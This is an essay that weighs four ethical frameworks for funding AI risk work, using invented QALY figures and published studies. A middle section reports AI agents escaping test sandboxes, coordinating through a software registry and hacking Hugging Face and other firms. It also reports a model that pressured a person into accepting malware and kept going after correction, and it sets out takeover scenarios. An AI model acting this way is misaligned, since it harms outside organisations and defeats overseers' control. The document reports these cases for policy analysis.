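# Ethical frameworks for choosing which AI risk work to prioritise

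## The decision, the options and the four frameworks

AI risk work is any research, policy, advocacy, legal or practical work that aims to reduce harm from present or future AI systems. It ranges from studying how to keep a very capable system under human control to giving legal help to someone denied a loan by a scoring program. Governments, foundations and individual donors fund this work, but none of them can fund all of it. Their choices depend partly on facts, such as how likely a given harm is and how much money already goes towards preventing it. They also depend on ethical judgements about whose interests count, whether many small benefits can outweigh a few large ones, and whether people who do not yet exist have any claim on money available now.

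Four ethical frameworks often come up in arguments about this choice. Utilitarians add up the welfare each option produces. Effective altruists look for the largest effect per unit of effort. Longtermists prioritise the far future, and relational ethicists start from relationships and responsibilities. An invented case makes it easier to see where the frameworks differ.

### The adviser's six options

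Suppose a foundation has set aside $10 million for AI risk work and asked an adviser where the money should go. The adviser has six options, each of which could use the whole sum.

Option A is research against loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes one way this could happen. An AI system with roughly human abilities designs better versions of itself until it far exceeds human ability. It gathers resources and removes threats to its survival, because both help with almost any goal, and eventually eliminates or permanently suppresses humanity. Option A research would try to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend.

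Option B is safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks. Greaves and MacAskill think people will probably soon be able to design viruses that are very contagious and very lethal, which a terrorist group or a state could release. Under option B, the foundation might pay for tests of whether an AI model gives such an attacker useful help, and for filters that block that help.

Option C is work to prevent the people who control AI from using it to seize power. In Greaves and MacAskill's scenario, an authoritarian country gains a decisive lead in AI and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellion, an AI army makes a coup impossible, and the ruler can hand control to an AI successor with the same goals, so the regime outlives him.

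Option D is audits and legal aid for people harmed by automated decisions today. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives the example of biased systems that affect a person's hiring prospects, credit score or criminal record.

Option E is advocacy for slower AI development. In the best-known example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023 calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow and colleagues recount that other researchers who work on the harms of AI criticised the letter, arguing that it directed attention to speculative risks and away from damage the industry was already doing.

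Option F is work on the welfare of AI systems themselves. It makes sense only if some of them are, or will become, moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. Greaves and MacAskill hold that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind support the idea of digital consciousness. They also find it plausible that conscious AI systems would have a moral status at least comparable to that of humans. If they are wrong, option F may have no beneficiaries.

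### What the money buys

To compare a pandemic with a wrongly refused loan, the adviser needs a common unit. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health, or a longer period in worse health that counts as equal to it. The standard way to account for chance is to calculate expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a $10 million grant lowers the probability of all 8 billion people dying by 1 in 10 million, it prevents an expected 800 deaths (8 billion divided by 10 million). That figure is an average over the possible outcomes. The grant almost certainly makes no difference to whether humanity survives, but in one case in 10 million it saves everyone.

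The table gives the invented figures for each option. They cover people alive now and assume that each person who would otherwise die has 40 years left in full health.

| Option | What $10 million buys | Calculation | Expected QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Research against loss of control | Lowers the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 10 million | 800 deaths × 40 years | 32,000 |
| B. Safeguards against AI-assisted biological attack | Lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people by 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 deaths × 40 years | 40,000 |
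| C. Work against the use of AI to seize power | Lowers the chance of a lasting world tyranny by 1 in 2 million | 8 billion people × 4 QALYs each ÷ 2 million | 16,000 |
| D. Audits and legal aid | Spares 20,000 people a loss of 0.25 QALY each | 20,000 × 0.25 | 5,000 |
| E. Advocacy for slower development | No figure | The frameworks disagree about whether it helps | None |
| F. Work on the welfare of AI systems | No figure | The frameworks disagree about whether it has beneficiaries | None |

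The options also differ in what they do for people not yet born. Extinction through loss of control would remove humanity's whole future, and the tyranny in option C would halve the future's value. Humanity would survive the pandemic in option B. Philosophers call extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, an existential catastrophe. Whether the tyranny qualifies depends on how large a loss counts as drastic.

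None of these figures is an estimate. Nobody knows what $10 million buys in most of these areas, and there is little published evidence to go on. Greaves and MacAskill cite a study whose three methods put the risk of an extinction-level pandemic over the next century at anywhere from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. For AI, they write that no hard quantitative evidence exists, and they offer what they regard as a cautious guess that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. Dividing both numbers by 100 gives the figure for option A, which is therefore familiar in this debate but still a guess.

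The invented figures keep the facts fixed, so if two advisers accept the same table and still recommend different grants, the difference must come from their ethics or from how they treat uncertainty.

### The four frameworks

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting each being's welfare equally. The online textbook chapter *Elements and Types of Utilitarianism* divides it into four elements, the first of which is consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine what one ought to do. Its companion chapter, *Introduction to Utilitarianism*, defines the other three: the value of an outcome depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it (welfarism), a given amount of well-being matters equally whoever has it (impartiality), and the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives it contains (aggregationism).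 Someone who thinks lying is wrong whatever its results rejects consequentialism, and someone who thinks parents may favour their own children rejects impartiality. Classical utilitarians also accept the total view, that adding a happy life makes the world better, so possible future people count in full. A utilitarian adviser cannot know in advance how a grant will turn out, so in practice they go by expected value.

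Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources, and the movement around that project. Pummer and MacAskill (2019) argue in *Effective Altruism*, an encyclopedia entry, that because it is a project and not a moral theory, it does not tell anyone what they are obliged to do, and that the many people who equate it with utilitarianism are making a category mistake. They illustrate the reason for the project by comparing the cost of preventing a death from malaria by distributing bednets, which the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates at about $3,500, with the roughly $9.5 million that the US government typically spends to save a life. Effective altruists are "cause neutral", meaning that they choose among problems by how much good they can do and not by personal connection. They also care about marginal impact, the difference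 made by the next dollar or worker given what others already do. For example, a grant for important work achieves little if another funder would have paid for that work anyway.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism goes further and makes it the most important feature of our most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill claim that, in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They define the far future as everything after some distant point, say 100 years from now. Their claims are comparative, so they allow for large benefits in the near future too.

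Relational ethics is a family of views that ground duties in relationships, care and shared life rather than in total welfare. It includes the ethics of care and Ubuntu, a southern African tradition which holds that a person becomes fully human through relationships with others. An adviser who reasons this way would ask who built the system that caused the harm, who profits from it, whether the foundation has ties to the people harmed, and whether those people have had any say in the grant. The table leaves out this information, and two options with the same number of QALYs could differ greatly on all of these points.

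### How the frameworks combine

The four frameworks are different kinds of thing, so one person can hold several of them. Utilitarianism is a theory of right action, effective altruism is a practical project, longtermism is a claim about priority, and relational ethics is a family of theories. A utilitarian may well be an effective altruist and a longtermist, and people often treat these three as a package in public debate.

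The frameworks can be partly combined. Pummer and MacAskill say that an effective altruist can give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, so long as the weight depends on how badly off people are and not on who they are. By their definition, effective altruists try to do the most good "without violating constraints", such as those against stealing and lying, and can have other projects in their lives. A donor who accepts special duties to her own community could meet those first and then give the rest of her money as an effective altruist, as long as her ties to the community don't decide where that money goes.

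A longtermist need not be a utilitarian either. Greaves and MacAskill argue for longtermism from a premise they expect most non-utilitarians to accept. When the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition applies and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best. They then argue that the most important decisions people face today meet these conditions, and that the options close to the best are those that do most for the far future. Their clearest case is a decision about where to direct money already set aside for altruistic purposes, which is the decision the adviser faces. The foundation will spend the $10 million whichever option it chooses, and none of the six requires it to break a serious moral rule.

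Some philosophers reject the aggregation that the argument relies on. They hold that a tiny expected benefit to each of a vast number of people gives no reason to act, however vast the number. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this view would also excuse a Briton in the Second World War from fighting, or a citizen from voting, since in each case the expected benefit to any one other person is tiny. In a note, they make the large concession that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, which a choice between near-future and far-future spending may well do. In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of views that reject or limit aggregation, and that its defenders would do better to attack those views than to adapt their own. So a longtermist can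 believe in moral prohibitions and in priority for the worse off, but will find it hard to avoid adding up small benefits across very many people.

### Why "near-term against long-term" is a poor label

People often describe the dispute over AI priorities as one between a near-term camp, which would fund option D, and a long-term camp, which would fund option A. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that this label runs together four separate dimensions:

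- Capabilities: whether to focus on current AI systems or on much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to focus on problems that are well understood or on more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to focus on impacts of every size or to give priority to the very large ones.

Each dimension is a matter of degree. The dimensions are not fully independent, since anyone who wants to work on the most extreme impacts may have to accept more speculation. But they vary separately often enough that the two camps are a bad guide to the six options. Option D deals with current systems, yet Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that such systems perpetuate could have very long-lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. Option B concerns an extreme harm that may not need AI much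 more advanced than today's. A reader who knew only that a funder was "long-term" could not tell whether it would prefer A, B or C.

The label also leads people to talk past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. The two men disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now.

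The label "long-term" has since become more misleading. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) notes that in 2020 the most respected forecast put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had fallen to single-digit years. He argues that calling an event "long-term" invites confusion when many experts think it may happen this decade, and he proposes dropping the terms "near-term" and "long-term". Häggström is a mathematician who sympathises mainly with the safety side, but his argument does not depend on the short forecasts being right. Bristow and colleagues also object to "near-term", because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and because the term can imply that people who work on them are short-sighted.

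Another, simpler reason is that all 32,000 QALYs for option A in the invented figures go to people alive now, so an adviser with no interest in the far future could still recommend it.

Prunkl and Whittlestone find two sorts of disagreement behind the label. Some disagreements are about values, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people who will live later, and whether the worst off should come first. The frameworks bear directly on these questions. Other disagreements are about facts, including how fast AI will progress, how severe each harm would be and whether anyone can do useful work on it yet. When the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, he was making a factual claim that it was too early for anyone to work productively on the problem. Utilitarians and relational ethicists alike could accept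 or reject that claim.

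## Checking the facts: likelihood, funding and whether the options compete

Before applying any ethical framework, the adviser can check how likely each harm is, how much money and staff already go towards preventing it, and whether work on one harm takes resources from work on another. Better evidence could settle many disagreements about these questions without anyone changing their values.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

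The most direct evidence on option A, research against loss of control, comes from 2026. In July, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the agents turned an internal software registry into a message board, used it to coordinate and searched for ways onto the internet. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but they were trying to succeed at the test.

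Other companies have had similar incidents. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Meta disclosed one case. Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their incidents to misconfigured tests that left the models connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents got around restrictions. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their websites.

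The total number of incidents depends on what one counts. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state alleged that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that tens of thousands of episodes are under investigation at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. She cites unnamed sources, and her figure includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the laboratory.

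Industry critics blame many of these events on poor security at the companies. This is another factual dispute. If the critics are right, the foundation should spend some of the money for option A on ordinary security engineering instead of research on what AI systems are trying to do.

### Whether extreme risk has any evidence behind it

Before 2025, critics often dismissed extreme risk from AI as speculation. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how public bodies assess risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks" and a *Washington Post* article that called the risk "purely hypothetical". Bristow and colleagues record the related complaint that researchers gave probabilities for catastrophes without evidence.

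That criticism is now too sweeping. For loss of control to end in catastrophe, AI systems would have to pursue goals by means their developers had forbidden, get past the barriers around them, persist when people tried to correct them, and be powerful enough to win. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that they can do the first two.

The evidence on persistence is thinner. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated computer network. It invented identities to pressure a real person into accepting malicious software. According to Associated Press, Anthropic found that once the attack had started, telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people did little to stop it. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to do this. Ignoring an instruction is also a much smaller failure than resisting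 a shutdown.

None of the incidents in the timeline suggests that an AI system could defeat a determined human effort to stop it. OpenAI was able to pause training on its most capable models. An adviser can therefore still think a catastrophe very unlikely, but can no longer say that nothing observed supports the concern.

### Evidence on the other harms

Evidence is also growing that AI helps human attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* explains that many of the weaknesses involved were familiar, and that AI let attackers exploit them faster and more cheaply. In one case Microsoft described, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting data from a service that protects digital secrets. South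 Korea's financial regulator reported 40 hacking incidents in about five weeks, but the article cautions that this figure covers every reported incident in the sector, whether or not AI played a part.

These attacks give some support to option B's premise that AI can make an attacker more capable, but they don't show that it can do so in biology. A model that finds flaws in software may be little help to someone trying to make a virus, who would also need materials and laboratory skill. To estimate that risk, the adviser needs tests of how much AI helps with that specific task. The attacks are even less relevant to option C, because a ruler who uses AI to seize power needs systems that obey him.

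There is little doubt that the harm in option D exists. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, cite Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study, which found that commercial gender-classification software was more accurate for some groups than for others. The amount of harm such systems do is still an open question. The adviser cannot work out from an accuracy gap how many people lost a job or a loan because of it, or how much worse their lives became. The invented figure of 20,000 people losing 0.25 QALY each needs evidence for both numbers.

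### What expert estimates can settle

Since nobody has observed human extinction, people often turn to expert opinion to estimate its likelihood. The most familiar number comes from a survey of machine learning researchers published in 2018, in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. The survey predates the systems now in use.

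Experts who worry about catastrophe don't all have the same one in mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent named the belief that such a catastrophe is impossible. Another named the belief that it would come from rogue AI, and said slow structural harms to society could accumulate instead. Two people could give the same probability of catastrophe and still want to fund different work, since option A does little about slow structural harms and option D might help.

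In the invented budget, the ranking of options A and D depends on the probability that AI kills everyone. If one adviser puts it at 5% and expects option A to lower it by 1 in 10 million, A removes one 500,000th of the risk and yields 32,000 expected QALYs. If a second adviser puts it at 1 in 10,000 and expects A to remove the same fraction, the expected benefit is only 64 QALYs, far below the 5,000 for option D. The two options are equal when the risk is about 0.8%. These advisers would rank A and D in opposite orders even if both were utilitarians who counted only people alive now.

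AI safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while AI ethics researchers think that has a negligible probability in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues suggest that this is arguably one of the root disagreements between the two communities. Arguments about urgency, regulation and resources follow partly from it.

### Money and people

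How much others already spend matters most to effective altruists, since an extra dollar often achieves more in a neglected field. Critics say work on extinction risk has taken money and talent needed for work on present harms. They also say its supporters have been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions. Some on the safety side deny the imbalance exists. Bristow and colleagues report both views as positions in the debate, not as findings about budgets.

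Roytburg and Miller counted the people working on safety and ethics, though only in academic research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was neither. They sorted the remaining 6,442 papers, and the people who wrote them, by which terms appeared.

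| Terms matched | Papers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 9,634 |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 7,264 |
| Both | 609 | 3,792 |
| Total | 6,442 | 20,690 |

The two fields published almost the same number of papers, and safety had about a third more authors. These figures are not evidence of a large imbalance in either direction, but the categories only loosely match the adviser's options. The safety list includes terms such as "jailbreaking" and "explainability", so many of those papers have little to do with extinction. The count also leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, as well as the work of lawyers, campaigners and policy staff.

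The number of papers on an option also doesn't measure its funding, so the adviser would need spending figures for each option, compiled in the same way. The comparison could change a great deal depending on whether the total for option A includes what AI companies spend on the safety of their own products.

### The claim that extinction diverts attention

The options compete for the foundation's own $10 million, because a dollar spent on A cannot go to D. The broader diversion claim is that attention to extinction reduces what society as a whole does about present harms. Roytburg and Miller describe one result as "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative future risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar view from the UK House of Lords, which concluded that apocalyptic concerns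 are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although catastrophic risks cannot be ruled out.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues' *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. A critic has to show that such talk has some effect, such as more hype and investment in AI, and that this effect draws effort away from present harms. A simpler explanation for the investment boom is that ChatGPT attracted money first and the worries followed. The paper takes two other cases more seriously. Technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms, and so could warnings that deal only with systems that do not yet exist and explicitly play down today's problems.

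The best experimental evidence concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

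The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the study's many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
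| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

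The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The only result that points clearly towards diversion is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This evidence counts against a simple version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses.

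The experiments don't show what happens to budgets or laws. Participants rated each harm on a separate scale, so they could rate all of them highly, whereas a legislature with limited committee time or a foundation with a limited budget has to choose. The participants were also members of the public who had read a few headlines, not officials or funders exposed to years of argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas, allocate funds and direct regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online essay, goes too far in treating the same experiments as proof that the diversion claim is false.

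To test the claim properly, researchers would have to follow funders over time, comparing grants for present harms before and after a funder took up extinction risk with those of similar funders that did not. For now, there are only scattered cases. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. California sued over the agent attacks a month later, as The Standard's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports. State law officers were evidently able to pursue both kinds of harm at about the same time, but these cases don't show whether they would have done more about either one alone.

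The two causes may even help each other politically. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), whose affiliations include campaigning organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public in a sustained way, and that people become more concerned about AI when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, someone running option E might win more support for slower development by talking about present harms.

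### How far the two research communities work apart

Competition for staff depends partly on whether the same people could do either job. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random.

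Some of their other results are weaker than they appear. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities, which Roytburg and Miller present as a sign of fragility. But when they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network. Chains of five co-authorships also connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, a smaller share than between ethics and safety. And 51% of the authors in this part of the study had matched terms from both lists, so a large middle group belongs to neither camp.

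If anything, separate networks suggest that a new grant for safety research would draw few people away from work on discrimination, at least in the short run. They do not show that the fields compete. The drawback of separation is that each field may miss methods the other has already developed.

### Work that serves both sides

Some work could reduce present and extreme harms together, most clearly independent audits and incident reporting. An outside auditor with access to a company's records could look for discrimination as well as AI agents that break out of test environments, and a duty to report incidents could cover both. Bristow and colleagues find that both communities want stronger regulation, impact assessments and more accountability for companies, and support many of the same policy proposals.

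Companies' own reports are not enough. In 2026, AI firms often disclosed agent incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents even when it is unsure of their significance. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants outside investigators to have much more than summaries, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

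OpenAI has since agreed to give METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes plans to study whether models covertly work against their developers, whether monitoring would catch them and how training shapes their behaviour. The listed subjects do not include discrimination. An audit serves both sides only if its scope explicitly includes both, and a foundation could make that a condition of its grant. Roytburg and Miller propose a test of this kind, in which a model must resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups fairly.

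## Ranking by total welfare

A utilitarian adviser lists everyone each grant could affect and estimates how much better or worse off each person would be. The adviser then multiplies each change by its probability, adds up the results and recommends the grant with the largest sum.

The invented figures are already the result of applying these steps to people alive now. If only those people count, safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks (B) rank first, followed by research against loss of control (A), work against the use of AI to seize power (C), and audits and legal aid (D).

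B's lead over A is small enough that a slightly different guess would reverse it. D is much further behind, since the legal aid would have to reach 160,000 people instead of 20,000 to match B.

The table gives each total divided by the number of people who share the benefit, because the totals don't show how widely each option spreads it.

| Option | Who shares the expected benefit | Average gain per person | Total in QALYs |
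|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 billion people | 2.6 minutes | 40,000 |
| A | 8 billion people | 2.1 minutes | 32,000 |
| C | 8 billion people | 1.1 minutes | 16,000 |
| D | 20,000 people | 3 months | 5,000 |

The minutes for A, B and C are averages over a tiny chance of saving a great many years of life. A utilitarian prefers two minutes for everyone alive to three months for 20,000 people because the sum is larger. Many critics of utilitarianism object to adding up benefits in this way. Utilitarians also disagree about whose welfare should be counted, which can by itself change the ranking.

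### Whether future people count

A utilitarian who accepts the total view must also count the people a grant would allow to exist. Suppose one more generation as large as today's could follow, with 8 billion people each living 80 years in full health, for a total of 640 billion QALYs. Option A raises the probability that this generation exists by 1 in 10 million, which adds 64,000 expected QALYs. The tyranny in option C would halve the generation's welfare, and the grant lowers the probability of tyranny by 1 in 2 million, which adds 160,000. Options B and D add nothing, provided the population recovers from the pandemic and the legal aid has no lasting effects.

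| Option | People alive now | With one future generation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32,000 | 96,000 |
| B | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| C | 16,000 | 176,000 |
| D | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The ranking is now C, A, B, D, although the grants' effects have not changed. One extra generation is enough to change the ranking, so the adviser doesn't need to be a strong longtermist to arrive at this order.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. People who never exist don't miss anything, so extinction harms only the people who die in it. Anyone who thinks a couple does nothing wrong by deciding not to have a child, however happy the child would have been, has some sympathy with this view. The narrow form of the view counts only people alive now, so an adviser who accepts it should use the first column.

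The total view also implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population whose members all live very well, because the larger one has more total welfare. Many people find this hard to accept, and the philosopher Derek Parfit called it the repugnant conclusion.

Many people would prefer a position in between. They see no duty to create people, but they want to protect whoever will be born. The non-identity problem makes this position difficult to hold. Who is born depends on which sperm fertilises which egg, and therefore on small details of when and how people conceive. Any policy with a large effect on the future changes those details, so a different set of people is born.

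Suppose the tyranny in option C takes over, and 60 years later a child is born into a life that is poor but still worth living. Without the tyranny, the child's parents would probably never have met, and the child would not have existed. The tyranny is therefore not worse for this child. If an outcome can be bad only by being worse for someone, the child's poverty doesn't count against the tyranny.

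In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) accepts that person-affecting views have this consequence. He describes a version that covers both existing people and people who will come to exist, but notes that actions taken now will typically leave no future person better or worse off, except for fetuses and fertilised eggs. So in practice this version comes close to counting only people alive now. Many philosophers take the example of the child as a reason to give up or revise person-affecting views. The total view avoids the problem because it compares amounts of welfare, regardless of whose it is.

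### Why the total view puts safety above speed

Utilitarians disagree among themselves about option E, advocacy for slower AI development, since the cost of a delay depends on who counts.

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom calculated the loss from delay on the total view, assuming that an advanced civilisation would settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If human minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

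Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk should take priority over developing technology as fast as possible, because a delay loses a small part of the future and an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the future, which is as bad as a rise of one percentage point in the chance of losing everything. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

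No realistic policy would delay technology by more than a few decades, so a utilitarian who holds the total view should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. This supports a campaign for slower development only if slower development is safer. If a pause moved the work to less careful developers and raised the risk even slightly, the same reasoning would count heavily against the pause.

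The 2003 paper also covers the person-affecting view, which counts only existing people. Extinction would cut about 40 years from each of roughly six billion lives, the population at the time. Bostrom regarded that as a disaster on the same broad scale as world poverty or disease, and so as very important but not more important than everything else. He added that if advanced technology could extend life enormously, people alive now would gain a great deal from it, but only if it arrived before they died. Someone who holds this view would therefore have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

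### When only people alive now count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns that complication into a series of calculations. The simplest one compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine improves until everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching gives people more expected years than never launching if

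(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so launching comes out ahead as long as the risk is below about 97%.

That figure is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If success only raised remaining life expectancy to 60 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the risk would have to be below 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, each of those years would count double, and the limit would rise to 67%.

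Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting is not safe. He argues that this makes surgery a better comparison than Russian roulette, which a player can safely decline to play.

The same assumption about life extension would increase the adviser's figures for A and B. If everyone who survived could expect to live 1,400 more years, each death in those options would mean losing 35 times as many QALYs as before. A would be worth 1.12 million expected QALYs and B 1.4 million, while D would stay at 5,000. B would still rank first and D last. The figure for C would depend on whether the tyrant shared the medicine.

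### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next model allows a delay, during which safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year also has a cost, because about 1 in 40 people die of other causes in the meantime. The best moment to launch is when the gain from another year of safety work no longer covers that loss. The formula in the paper's appendix is equivalent to launching once the risk has fallen to

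(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast safety work lowers the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to the threshold.

Slower safety progress can justify a longer delay before launch, but not if progress is very slow. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 3.9 years if safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, and 9.4 years if it removes a tenth. If it removes only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because people would die faster than the risk fell.

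The next table shows how the best delay changes as Bostrom adds other considerations. The values come from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and are for the case where safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
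| Later years count for less (3% annual discount) | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Same discount, and life is twice as good after the launch | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As above, but extra years matter less to people who already have many | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay in the second row because most of the benefit from a launch lies centuries away. It also lowers the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching. At a discount rate of 3%, that risk falls from 97% to about 44%, because a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 present years and one of 40 years is worth about 18. However, a utilitarian may not be able to use this as a reason for caution. Bostrom noted in 2003 that utilitarians commonly think it wrong to discount moral goods just because they come later.

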